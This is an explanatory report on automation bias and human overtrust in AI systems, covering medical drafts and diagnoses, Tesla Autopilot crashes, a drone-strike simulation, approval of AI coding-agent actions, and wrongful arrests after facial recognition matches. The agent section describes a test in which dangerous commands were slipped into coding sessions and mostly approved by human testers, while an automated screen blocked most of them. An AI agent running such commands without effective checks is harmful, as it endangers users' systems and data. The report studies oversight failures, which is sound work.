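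The catch rates in the table are invented, and a fall from 75% to 20% is steep. Low catch rates are plausible, since students in Skitka's experiment resisted about 35% of the aid's wrong instructions. But she tested only one level of reliability, so her results cannot show how quickly checking declines as a system improves.

The share of errors that reviewers catch can also fall without any change in their trust. If a system made 100 typing errors and 100 errors about the rules, and reviewers caught them at the rates Beck and colleagues found (82% and 31%), they would catch 113 of the 200 errors, or 57%. If developers then removed all the typing errors, equally careful reviewers would catch only 31% of the remaining errors, even though the number they missed would fall from 87 to 69. An organisation whose staff catch a smaller share of errors therefore needs to know what kinds of error remain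 before it blames complacency.

Trust can also increase the other terms in the formula. A manager who is pleased with the newest system may use it for 30,000 decisions instead of 10,000, which would raise the number of uncaught errors from 80 to 240. The manager may also start using it for more serious decisions. If an error in a routine letter costs £20 to correct and an error in a benefit decision costs the claimant £2,000, one uncaught benefit error does as much harm as 100 in letters.

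Even rare errors add up when a system is widely used. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them acted on one answer a week, and one in a million of those answers contained a harmful error that nobody caught, there would be 700 cases a week. Such a total does not prove that people are worse off, because it leaves out the mistakes they would have made without the system and the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject.

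### Whether following good advice is a mistake

One could argue that the behaviour in these experiments is mostly sensible. The aid's instructions in Skitka's experiment were right 94% of the time, and its users did better overall than people without it. People can also lose accuracy by giving good advice too little weight, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found among radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

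This reply is partly right. A check is worth making if

error rate × chance that the check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

A reviewer who checks less as a system improves may be calibrating their trust correctly. If 2% of a program's decisions are wrong, each error costs £1,000 and a check finds 60% of the errors, checking a decision saves £12 on average. That is worthwhile if the check costs £5. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the check saves only £3 and is no longer worthwhile.

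But the error often harms someone other than the reviewer. The reviewer saves five minutes, while the claimant loses the £1,000, so checking less can be rational for the reviewer and still do more harm than good. It also makes human review less of a safeguard. If the reviewer accepts every decision, all the program's errors reach the public, even when the organisation is counting on the review to stop them.

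A reviewer who knows how reliable a program is on average may still be unable to tell which outputs are wrong. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. Two reviewers know this error rate, and each has time to check 100 decisions. If one of them picks at random, those checks will include only two of the errors on average, while a reviewer who can spot suspicious cases might include 12.

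Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, tested whether people follow advice more when it is right. They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that supposedly came from either an AI or other people. The researchers did not tell participants that the guidance was right for half the faces. On average, participants agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance "strategically", relying on it more when it was useful.

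That conclusion seems too generous, because people can judge many of these faces without help. In an earlier study, unaided participants were right about 67% of the time. At that rate, someone who ignored the guidance would still agree with it on about 27 of the 40 faces where it was right and 13 of the 40 where it was wrong. The guidance therefore seems to have raised agreement by about four faces in each group of 40, whether it was right or wrong. The participants had some ability to judge faces, but there is little evidence in these figures that they could tell good guidance from bad.

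Overall accuracy was also similar whether the guidance was labelled as AI (66%) or human (67%), and participants were no more likely to follow guidance from an AI than from other people. However, as with the greenhouse gas figures, attitudes were related to performance. Pearson and colleagues report that among participants given AI guidance, those with more positive views of AI were worse at telling real faces from computer-generated ones. Among those given human guidance, trust in other people showed no such relationship.

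People who said they always used the guidance were 5 percentage points less accurate than those who said they sometimes used it, and 8 points less accurate than those who said they never did. Participants chose how much to use the guidance, so other differences between the groups could explain these gaps. They also learned the right answers only in three practice rounds, so they had little chance to discover that the guidance was no better than a coin toss.

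## Safety harms in medicine, driving and weapons use

The harm an AI error does depends partly on how long someone has to notice it and whether they can still correct it. A doctor can usually reconsider a diagnosis or order another test. A driver may have only five seconds to react, and a drone operator cannot undo a missile strike.

### Draft messages and scans

Many patients write to their doctor through an online portal, and some clinics use a language model to draft the replies. The doctor is supposed to read the patient's message, correct the draft and send it, often between appointments. If the draft fails to tell someone with chest pain to seek urgent care and the doctor misses the omission, the patient receives the reply under the doctor's name, usually without anyone else checking it.

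A 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine tested how well primary care doctors catch errors in AI-generated drafts. Medical Economics reported that most of them missed critical mistakes. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Some of these drafts contained factual errors and others left out something important. Omissions are probably harder to catch because every sentence in the draft can be true.

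Doctors seem to use these drafts more cautiously in their daily work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Many edits may only have shortened the text or changed its tone, so they don't prove that the doctors looked for errors. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. This suggests that clinics would lose little time by using fewer drafts, though many clinicians in the pilots felt that drafts lightened their workload.

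In one study, forty clinicians examined magnetic resonance images of 200 knees for a torn ligament, with and without an AI's help. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

In 1,000 readings, those figures mean 128 mistakes without the AI and 36 with it. If wrong suggestions from the AI caused about 17 of the 36, the AI must also have prevented about 109 other mistakes. Even with considerable automation bias, clinicians were far more accurate with the AI than without it, and they would do better still if they could tell which of its suggestions to reject.

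The balance can change when a system is wrong more often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

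Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, and an error rate of 30% after a perfect start is a severe test. The experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a specialist, but it doesn't measure how many cancers radiologists miss because of AI.

### Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

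Doctors also ask language models for help with diagnosis. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them, and about 70% of participants in each of the trial's two groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

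In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, half of the doctors saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw the original recommendations. Their preferred diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, this 14-point gap in correct diagnoses would be about 29 points on those cases.

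The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether such unreliable advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been without help.

In a 2026 trial, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong on three cases for every doctor. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged across three language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true difference could plausibly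 be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The warnings did not supply a diagnosis, so some of the doctors who didn't see them probably knew enough to do better but had not looked closely enough.

Doctors also look for their own signs that an answer is reliable. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. Doctors corrected a wrong answer 64% of the time when the model was right, but gave up a right answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong.

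Doctors were much more likely to follow the model's advice, right or wrong, when it came with a supporting citation. With a citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Answers with citations may have differed from the others in other ways, so the citation may not account for the whole gap. Still, the mere presence of a citation seems to have reassured many doctors. Looking for one would be reasonable if they then opened the source and checked that it supported the answer.

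Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the system explained its reasoning visually.

The same paper summarises trials in which doctors may have relied on AI too little. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. Doctors apparently missed some of the help it could have given because they rejected it or did not know how to ask for it. In a later trial of decisions about patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

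Patients can also benefit from a model when a specialist is expected to correct it. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists said that 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model, contained clinically significant hallucinations. The cardiologists usually noticed these hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they used AMIE. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that gain. The doctors who benefit most from AI may therefore also be the least able to recognise its errors.

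### Supervising a partly automated car

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes without waiting for approval. The driver has to watch the road constantly and take over if the car does something wrong or fails to do something it should. Engineers classify this as Level 2 automation.

Supervising is hard partly because there is usually nothing to correct, so attention drifts. Even an attentive driver has to decide whether to intervene. Suppose a driver at 65 mph sees a stationary lorry five seconds ahead. If they are driving manually, take a second and a half to react and brake firmly on a dry road, they can stop with about 40 metres to spare. A driver using Autopilot who has seen it brake for many lorries may wait two extra seconds to see whether it will brake again. If it doesn't, the driver will brake too late and hit the lorry at about 35 mph.

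The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 956 reported crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot turned out not to be involved. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports 14 deaths in the remaining 467 crashes. In 211 of these crashes, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

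According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. Investigators could also determine how drivers had reacted in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path.

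These figures leave out drivers who noticed a hazard in time and avoided a crash, so they do not show how often people using Autopilot stop paying attention. Inattentive drivers also crash cars without Autopilot. But the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged, which suggests that the car's monitoring was a poor test of whether they were watching the road.

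The car's design may have encouraged drivers to do less. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and its steering function switched off if the driver persisted. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. In 55 of the crashes NHTSA studied in detail, drivers appeared to have switched off the steering function by accident while the cruise control stayed on, and 43 of those cars crashed within five seconds. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests the driver is not in control. Other manufacturers tend to use words like "assist".

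NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve the warnings and controls. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another to find out whether the changes had worked.

In 2019 a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and was looking for it when his Tesla ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned him two thirds of the responsibility and Tesla one third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most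 of it in punitive damages. Under the verdict, a manufacturer can share the blame for a driver's misplaced trust even when the driver has plainly been careless.

It is unknown how much safety drivers would lose by using Autopilot less. Autopilot could prevent crashes by keeping a car in its lane and a safe distance from the one in front, but the number of crashes that happen with it on is uncertain. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data only from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla's published crash rates usually count only these crashes too. However, drivers can keep using Autopilot while trusting it less. If they watch the road more closely, they keep whatever safety benefit it has and mainly give up the chance to relax or do something else.

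### Decisions to kill in a drone simulation

Software can help a military operator judge whether the people in an image are enemies or civilians, and it can recommend whether to fire. The operator may have to decide quickly, from incomplete information, and may not learn whether the decision was right.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone experiments on how people respond when an AI disagrees with them about such a decision. Participants first saw a reminder that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

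A robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. After they answered, it agreed or disagreed with them at random, which they did not know. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The first experiment took place in a university laboratory, and the second was online with a more varied group.

| | Laboratory | Online |
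|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed after it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's disagreement therefore lowered participants' accuracy by 18 percentage points in the laboratory and 24 online. Because the robot disagreed only about half the time, and participants almost never changed an answer when it agreed, their accuracy over all 12 rounds would have fallen by roughly half as much, or 9 and 12 points.

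Changing an answer would have been reasonable if the robot had been good at the task. If it had been right 80% of the time and the participant 72%, with their mistakes unrelated, the robot would have been right in about 61% of their disagreements. Participants were also unsure of themselves. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100, and those who gave way had been less confident than those who didn't. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was competent without having seen any evidence of it. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and those who thought it more intelligent were more likely to give way.

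A humanlike appearance mattered much less. Online participants reversed their answers 68% of the time when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. Answering before they saw the machine's verdict did not protect them. Students who answered first in the soldier-spotting experiments mostly rejected the detector, but they had learned how accurate it was, whereas Holbrook and colleagues never told participants whether they or the machine had been right.

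Holbrook and colleagues say that their task, a memory game with flashing symbols, does not resemble real procedures for identifying targets, and they recommend repeating the research with soldiers and police officers. Trained operators might know the software's record, have other intelligence and share the decision with colleagues. They might also be under far more stress than the participants, who took the task seriously but knew that nobody would die. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often soldiers defer to AI.

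People also say they are wary of AI advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants who received advice from a robot often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following the advice blindly. Their accounts of their own reasoning may not match how they behave, as the cross-cultural preprint on moral advice found. Still, people may well defer more to software about what is in a picture than about whether killing is justified.

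Rejecting AI advice could also lead to deaths. Holbrook and colleagues note that US drone strikes have killed hundreds of civilians by official counts, and thousands by independent estimates, partly because of errors in human judgement. Software that identified civilians more accurately than people do could prevent some of those deaths if operators were willing to change their minds in response to its advice. The researchers' experiments cannot show how many deaths it would prevent, because the robot's advice was designed to be worthless.

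### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as editing files, running commands and sending data to other computers. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve each action or proceed without asking. A mistake may only break unfinished code, but it can also delete a company's database or publish confidential information.

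People give AI agents more freedom as they get used to them. In a 2026 study by Anthropic, new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, The Decoder reported. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. According to Anthropic, new users have less need to interrupt because they approve each step first, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

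That is a plausible account of how supervision changes with experience, but more interruptions do not necessarily mean users catch more mistakes. A user might interrupt to add an instruction or change the plan. To stop a harmful action, they also have to notice it before the agent completes it, which could be difficult if they have left the agent running to do something else.

Requiring users to approve every action an AI system takes may not make it much safer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. This alone doesn't prove overtrust, because most requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about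 5% after 50 or more requests.

A separate program that screens each command blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only six that it had let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%, letting 110 through.

The results come from a company announcing that its product would use this screening by default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone protecting a real database. Users also seem able to pay more attention when a request gives them something substantial to judge, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Still, the fall in refusals over a session is consistent with people paying less attention after a long run of harmless requests.

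Going back to approving every action would also slow people down. Anthropic says business customers who use the automatic screening complete about 25% more sets of code changes, although this may be because the most productive teams adopted it first. For high-stakes changes to systems already in use, the company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

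## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

Detectives usually have time to check a suspect's name that comes from facial recognition software. Yet US police have arrested at least 16 people after false matches. Some of them lived hundreds of miles from the crime and had work or bank records that could have cleared them before the arrest.

### How a face search works

An investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera. Facial recognition software converts the face into a numerical code called a template and compares it with the templates in a gallery, such as a database of mugshots and driving licence photos. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the investigator receives a list of the people with the highest scores.

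One gallery that Florida police use held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested after a false match. A gallery that large probably contains several people who look like the offender. Unless the operator has set a high minimum similarity score, the software will return the closest faces even if the offender isn't in the gallery, and every name on the list will then be wrong. If he is in the gallery, he may still be far down the list, especially if the picture police submit is blurred or shows him facing away from the camera.

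Police in Western Australia use the cameras to look for people whose names are already on a list. By contrast, when police search for a match to an unknown face, they start without a suspect, so the only thing connecting the person they find to the crime may be their appearance.

The score measures how similar two templates are, on a scale the software's designers chose. Some systems give a percentage and others a number from 0 to 1,000. An "85% match" therefore doesn't mean an 85% chance that the two pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on how many people are in the gallery, how often strangers get such a high score, and how likely the offender is to be in the gallery.

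The chance that a high-scoring match is the offender depends on how many people are in the gallery and whether the offender is one of them. In a hypothetical example, the offender is in the gallery and scores at least 85%, as would one stranger in ten million. A gallery of 40 million people would contain about four such strangers, so about one in five people with such a score would be the offender. In a city's gallery of 400,000 people, a stranger would score that high in about one search in 25, so about 96% of such matches would be right. If the offender is not in the gallery, every match is wrong, whatever the score.

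Matches with very high similarity scores can also be wrong. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes a sworn statement by a former security guard at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He said he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, and that about half of all alerts were false. The casino's security director put the share of false alerts at around 10%.

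### The arrest of Jalil Richardson

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park and learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. According to Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026), the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office obtained security footage of the car park and a copy of a fake Georgia identity card that the seller had given the buyer.

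An investigator ran the footage through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and says he had never been to Florida. Officers showed the buyer a line-up that included Richardson's photo, and the buyer picked him. The buyer's brother, who had been at the sale, viewed a line-up separately and also picked Richardson. Police then got a warrant to arrest him. Prosecutors later said the match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest.

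Richardson learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home about an unrelated disturbance, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his*. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that he spent another 53 in Jacksonville.

Richardson's lawyer gave the police time cards showing he had been at work in Charlotte when the car was sold. The time cards did not satisfy police or prosecutors at first, Atlanta Black Star reports, and prosecutors dropped the charges only in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his home, his car and custody of two of his ten children.

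### Why the line-ups did not confirm the match

The sheriff's office denies that facial recognition was "the deciding factor" in the arrest. In a statement published in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, it says the software only suggested a possible suspect. It adds that both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller before they identified Richardson, and that a judge later found probable cause. But Richardson's wife says an officer told her the 85% match was the reason for the charges.

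The software had selected Richardson because he looked like the man in the footage, so he was also likely to look like the seller the witnesses remembered. That made their identifications weaker evidence than they would normally be from two people who had a good look at the seller. Police usually make up the rest of a line-up with "fillers", people they know to be innocent who look somewhat like the suspect. An innocent suspect chosen for his resemblance to the offender will probably look more like the offender than any of the fillers do, so even a witness who remembers the offender fairly well may pick him.

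Suppose witnesses pick the real offender 80% of the time when he is in the line-up. Suppose also that they pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police found him through something unrelated to his appearance, such as a phone number, but 60% of the time if he is a lookalike from a face search. The table shows how likely a suspect is to be guilty if the chance of guilt was 20% before the line-up and the witnesses choose independently.

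| Evidence | Suspect found through a phone number | Suspect found through a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Before the line-up | 20% | 20% |
| One witness picks him | 67% | 25% |
| Two witnesses pick him | 94% | 31% |

The percentages are invented, and half an hour with the seller may have made these witnesses better than most at rejecting a lookalike. Still, both picked a man who was 400 miles away at the time. Richardson also says the other men in the line-up looked nothing like him. If so, the witnesses had little choice, which would be a fault in any line-up.

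*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, links at least seven of 14 known wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. According to the ACLU of Minnesota, police in three Detroit cases obtained the warrant using only a false match and a line-up built around it.

In other cases an officer only compared the two photographs. This check has the same weakness, because the software selected the suspect's face for its similarity. Fingerprints, phone locations and work records are better checks because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

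### Three other arrests

Police used facial recognition differently in the cases of Robert Dillon, Angela Lipps and Kimberlee Williams, but all three lived far from the crimes. Richardson's arrest date in the table comes from counting back 86 days from his release in May 2026.

| Person | Time from crime to arrest | Identification after the match | Time in jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalil Richardson | 10 to 11 months | Line-ups with two witnesses | 86 days |
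| Robert Dillon | 9 months | Line-up with one witness | Overnight |
| Angela Lipps | 2 to 3 months | Disputed | 163 days |
| Kimberlee Williams | About a year and a half | Officers compared photos | About six months |

Jacksonville Beach police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in November 2023. The lead officer's notes recorded a "93% match" with Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. According to the ACLU, the suspect was reportedly a regular customer, and a number plate database search indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around that date. The complaint alleges that the officer left this evidence out of his warrant application, and that the witness who picked Dillon from a line-up had not seen the crime.

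Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, became a suspect in a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from the thief's fake identity card through facial recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that Fargo's police chief later said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that the search had also included surveillance photos of the thief. This was a serious mistake because the photo on a fake card may not show the person using it, so even a correct match would not have placed Lipps in the bank.

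News reports put Lipps's time in jail at anywhere from five to six months. She was arrested on 14 July 2025 and released around 24 December, about 163 days later, or a little over five months. Lipps says she spent 108 of those days in Tennessee, which leaves about 55 in North Dakota. Court records link part of her time in Tennessee to probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. The false match led to her arrest but may not explain all of her time in jail.

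Williams lived in Oklahoma when someone used stolen identities to withdraw money from banks in Maryland. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to a mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. Yu and Wessler report that the bank investigator told police in one county that facial recognition had identified her, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. This description made a software suggestion from an unknown person look like another police force's suspicion.

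Officers compared the photos and thought they matched. "It's very obvious it's you," one told Williams, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*. She had previous convictions for writing bad cheques, which probably made the match seem more plausible. She offered to take a lie detector test and said relatives could confirm where she had been.

### How many cases there are

The ACLU keeps a list of people whom US police wrongly arrested after false matches. It had 14 names in April 2026 and 15 by June. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a policy organisation, put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*.

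That is up from five in April 2023, according to Marketplace's *How facial-recognition technology can lead to wrongful arrests* (2023). The increase does not show how quickly wrongful arrests are becoming more common, because some cases take years to emerge. Police arrested Williams in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026.

The true number is almost certainly higher. A case reaches the list only if someone discovers that police used a face search, and police don't always disclose this. Montgomery County police did not mention the search when they sought charges against Williams, and the ACLU's Nate Freed Wessler says some officers avoid making notes about their use of AI. An innocent person who pleads guilty may never learn how the police found them.

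Even when an arrest is known, it can be hard to tell whether facial recognition led to it. Police in Minnesota held Kylese Perryman for five days in 2021 over a carjacking and robberies. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) reports that it was unclear whether facial recognition software or a detective comparing photos had misidentified him. His name is not among the 14 on the April list.

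The first six people known to have reported such arrests were all Black, according to the ACLU. Most people on the list in 2026 are also Black, but it now includes white people such as Dillon and Williams. With so few known cases and no record of the rest, the list can't show how much greater the risk is for Black people. It also can't show how often searches lead to wrongful arrests, because that would require knowing how many searches US police carry out.

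### Lawsuits in late 2026

The clearest recent ruling comes from Kentucky, where police in the city of Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that the US constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also ruled that the detective cannot, at this stage, claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits over their work. He did not decide whether the detective is liable.

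Lipps sued Fargo and its detective for $10 million in September 2026. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the defendants deny breaking the law and claim qualified immunity in their reply. They say investigators also used methods other than facial recognition, and deny that the detective presented Lipps as positively identified. But the city admits that its police had neither a written policy nor in-house training on facial recognition.

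The ACLU amended Dillon's complaint in July 2026, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has declined to comment on the lawsuit. The ACLU says Williams has run out of time to sue, and it has instead asked three Maryland police departments to apologize and change their policies.

### What the technology helps police do

Police leaders don't generally claim that a match is enough for an arrest. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of any detective who offered only a match as probable cause: "I would probably kick you out of my office." Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* reports that Dillon accepts facial recognition can be "a tool in the toolbox" but says it doesn't replace police work.

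Facial recognition does help police find people. Eurasia Review cites British government figures linking live facial recognition to 962 arrests in London in the year to September 2025, and police in Western Australia reported 79 arrests in the first three months of their trial. Comparing these totals with the much smaller count of known wrongful arrests would be misleading. The totals come from live cameras that check faces against a list, whereas Richardson, Dillon, Lipps and Williams became suspects through searches to identify an unknown person. The totals also don't show how many of the arrests were justified, or how many police would have made without the technology.

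Searches for unknown people can be valuable too. British police run more than 25,000 a month on their national database. If a search produces the right name and detectives then find the stolen goods at that person's home, the search may have solved a crime that would otherwise have had no suspect. Unlike a line-up, the goods are evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face.

### Overtrust, poor investigation or lack of time

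Overtrust is clearest when an officer explains away evidence that a match is wrong. In 2023 a Reno casino's facial recognition system flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a driving licence in a different name from the banned man's. According to Biometric Update, the arresting officer suggested that a state motor vehicle department employee might have conspired to provide it. A detective later watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger.

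The evidence is more mixed for Lipps. She claims in her complaint that West Fargo police saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If so, a more cautious department could have avoided Fargo's mistake. But Fargo's detectives also misunderstood which photos the search had used. Someone with a realistic view of the software's accuracy could have had the same misunderstanding, though they should still have looked for other evidence before seeking a warrant.

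In Richardson's case, the police consulted two witnesses after the match, so they don't seem to have simply trusted the score. Their main error may have been to treat the line-ups as independent evidence, a mistake that even a detective who distrusted the software could make. They also failed to find out whether Richardson had been in Florida, which was poor investigation whatever they thought of the match. In Dillon's case, the officer allegedly left out evidence against the match. Automation bias could explain this, but so could attachment to a suspect or deliberate misconduct.

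Overtrust in AI explains even less about why two of the three Maryland counties charged Williams. If officers there knew only that someone had "recognized" her, they may not have known software was involved. They seem to have relied too much on another police force's suspicion and on their own comparison of the photos.

Lack of time is a weak explanation for all four arrests in the table, because at least several weeks passed between each crime and the arrest. Detectives may have had many other cases, but asking an employer for a time sheet or a suspect for bank records takes much less work than extraditing someone from another state.

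Police also arrested innocent people on weak evidence before they had facial recognition, and we cannot tell from these cases whether the same detectives would have checked an informant's tip more carefully. But careless checking is more dangerous with facial recognition because each search covers so many people. An informant usually names someone with some connection to the place or the people involved, while a face search can return a stranger 1,200 miles away, so it is especially important to check where that person was at the time of the crime.

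## When courts and agencies presume the computer is right

Jalil Richardson had time cards showing he was at work in Charlotte when someone sold a stolen car in Jacksonville. Evidence like that is harder to find when the accusation is about a computer's own records, for example that a shop's accounts are £20,000 short. If a court or agency presumes that the system is right, the accused has to find a fault in it, even though usually only the organisation that runs the system can examine it.

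### How the burden of proof moves

Suppose a shop accuses a cashier of theft because the till holds £500 less than the software calculated. The shop has to prove that the money is missing and that the cashier took it. If the court accepts the software's figure as fact, the shop has already proved that the money is missing, and the cashier looks likely to have taken it if nobody else used the till. The shop still has to prove guilt, but in practice the cashier has to disprove its main evidence.

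As with gun alerts, even a very reliable system can be poor evidence when real cases are rare. In a hypothetical example, 12,000 branches each produce a set of accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 2,000 sets. That makes 72 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest managers cause another 48, the software causes 60% of all shortfalls, even though 99.95% of the accounts contain no false shortfall.

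### The Horizon convictions

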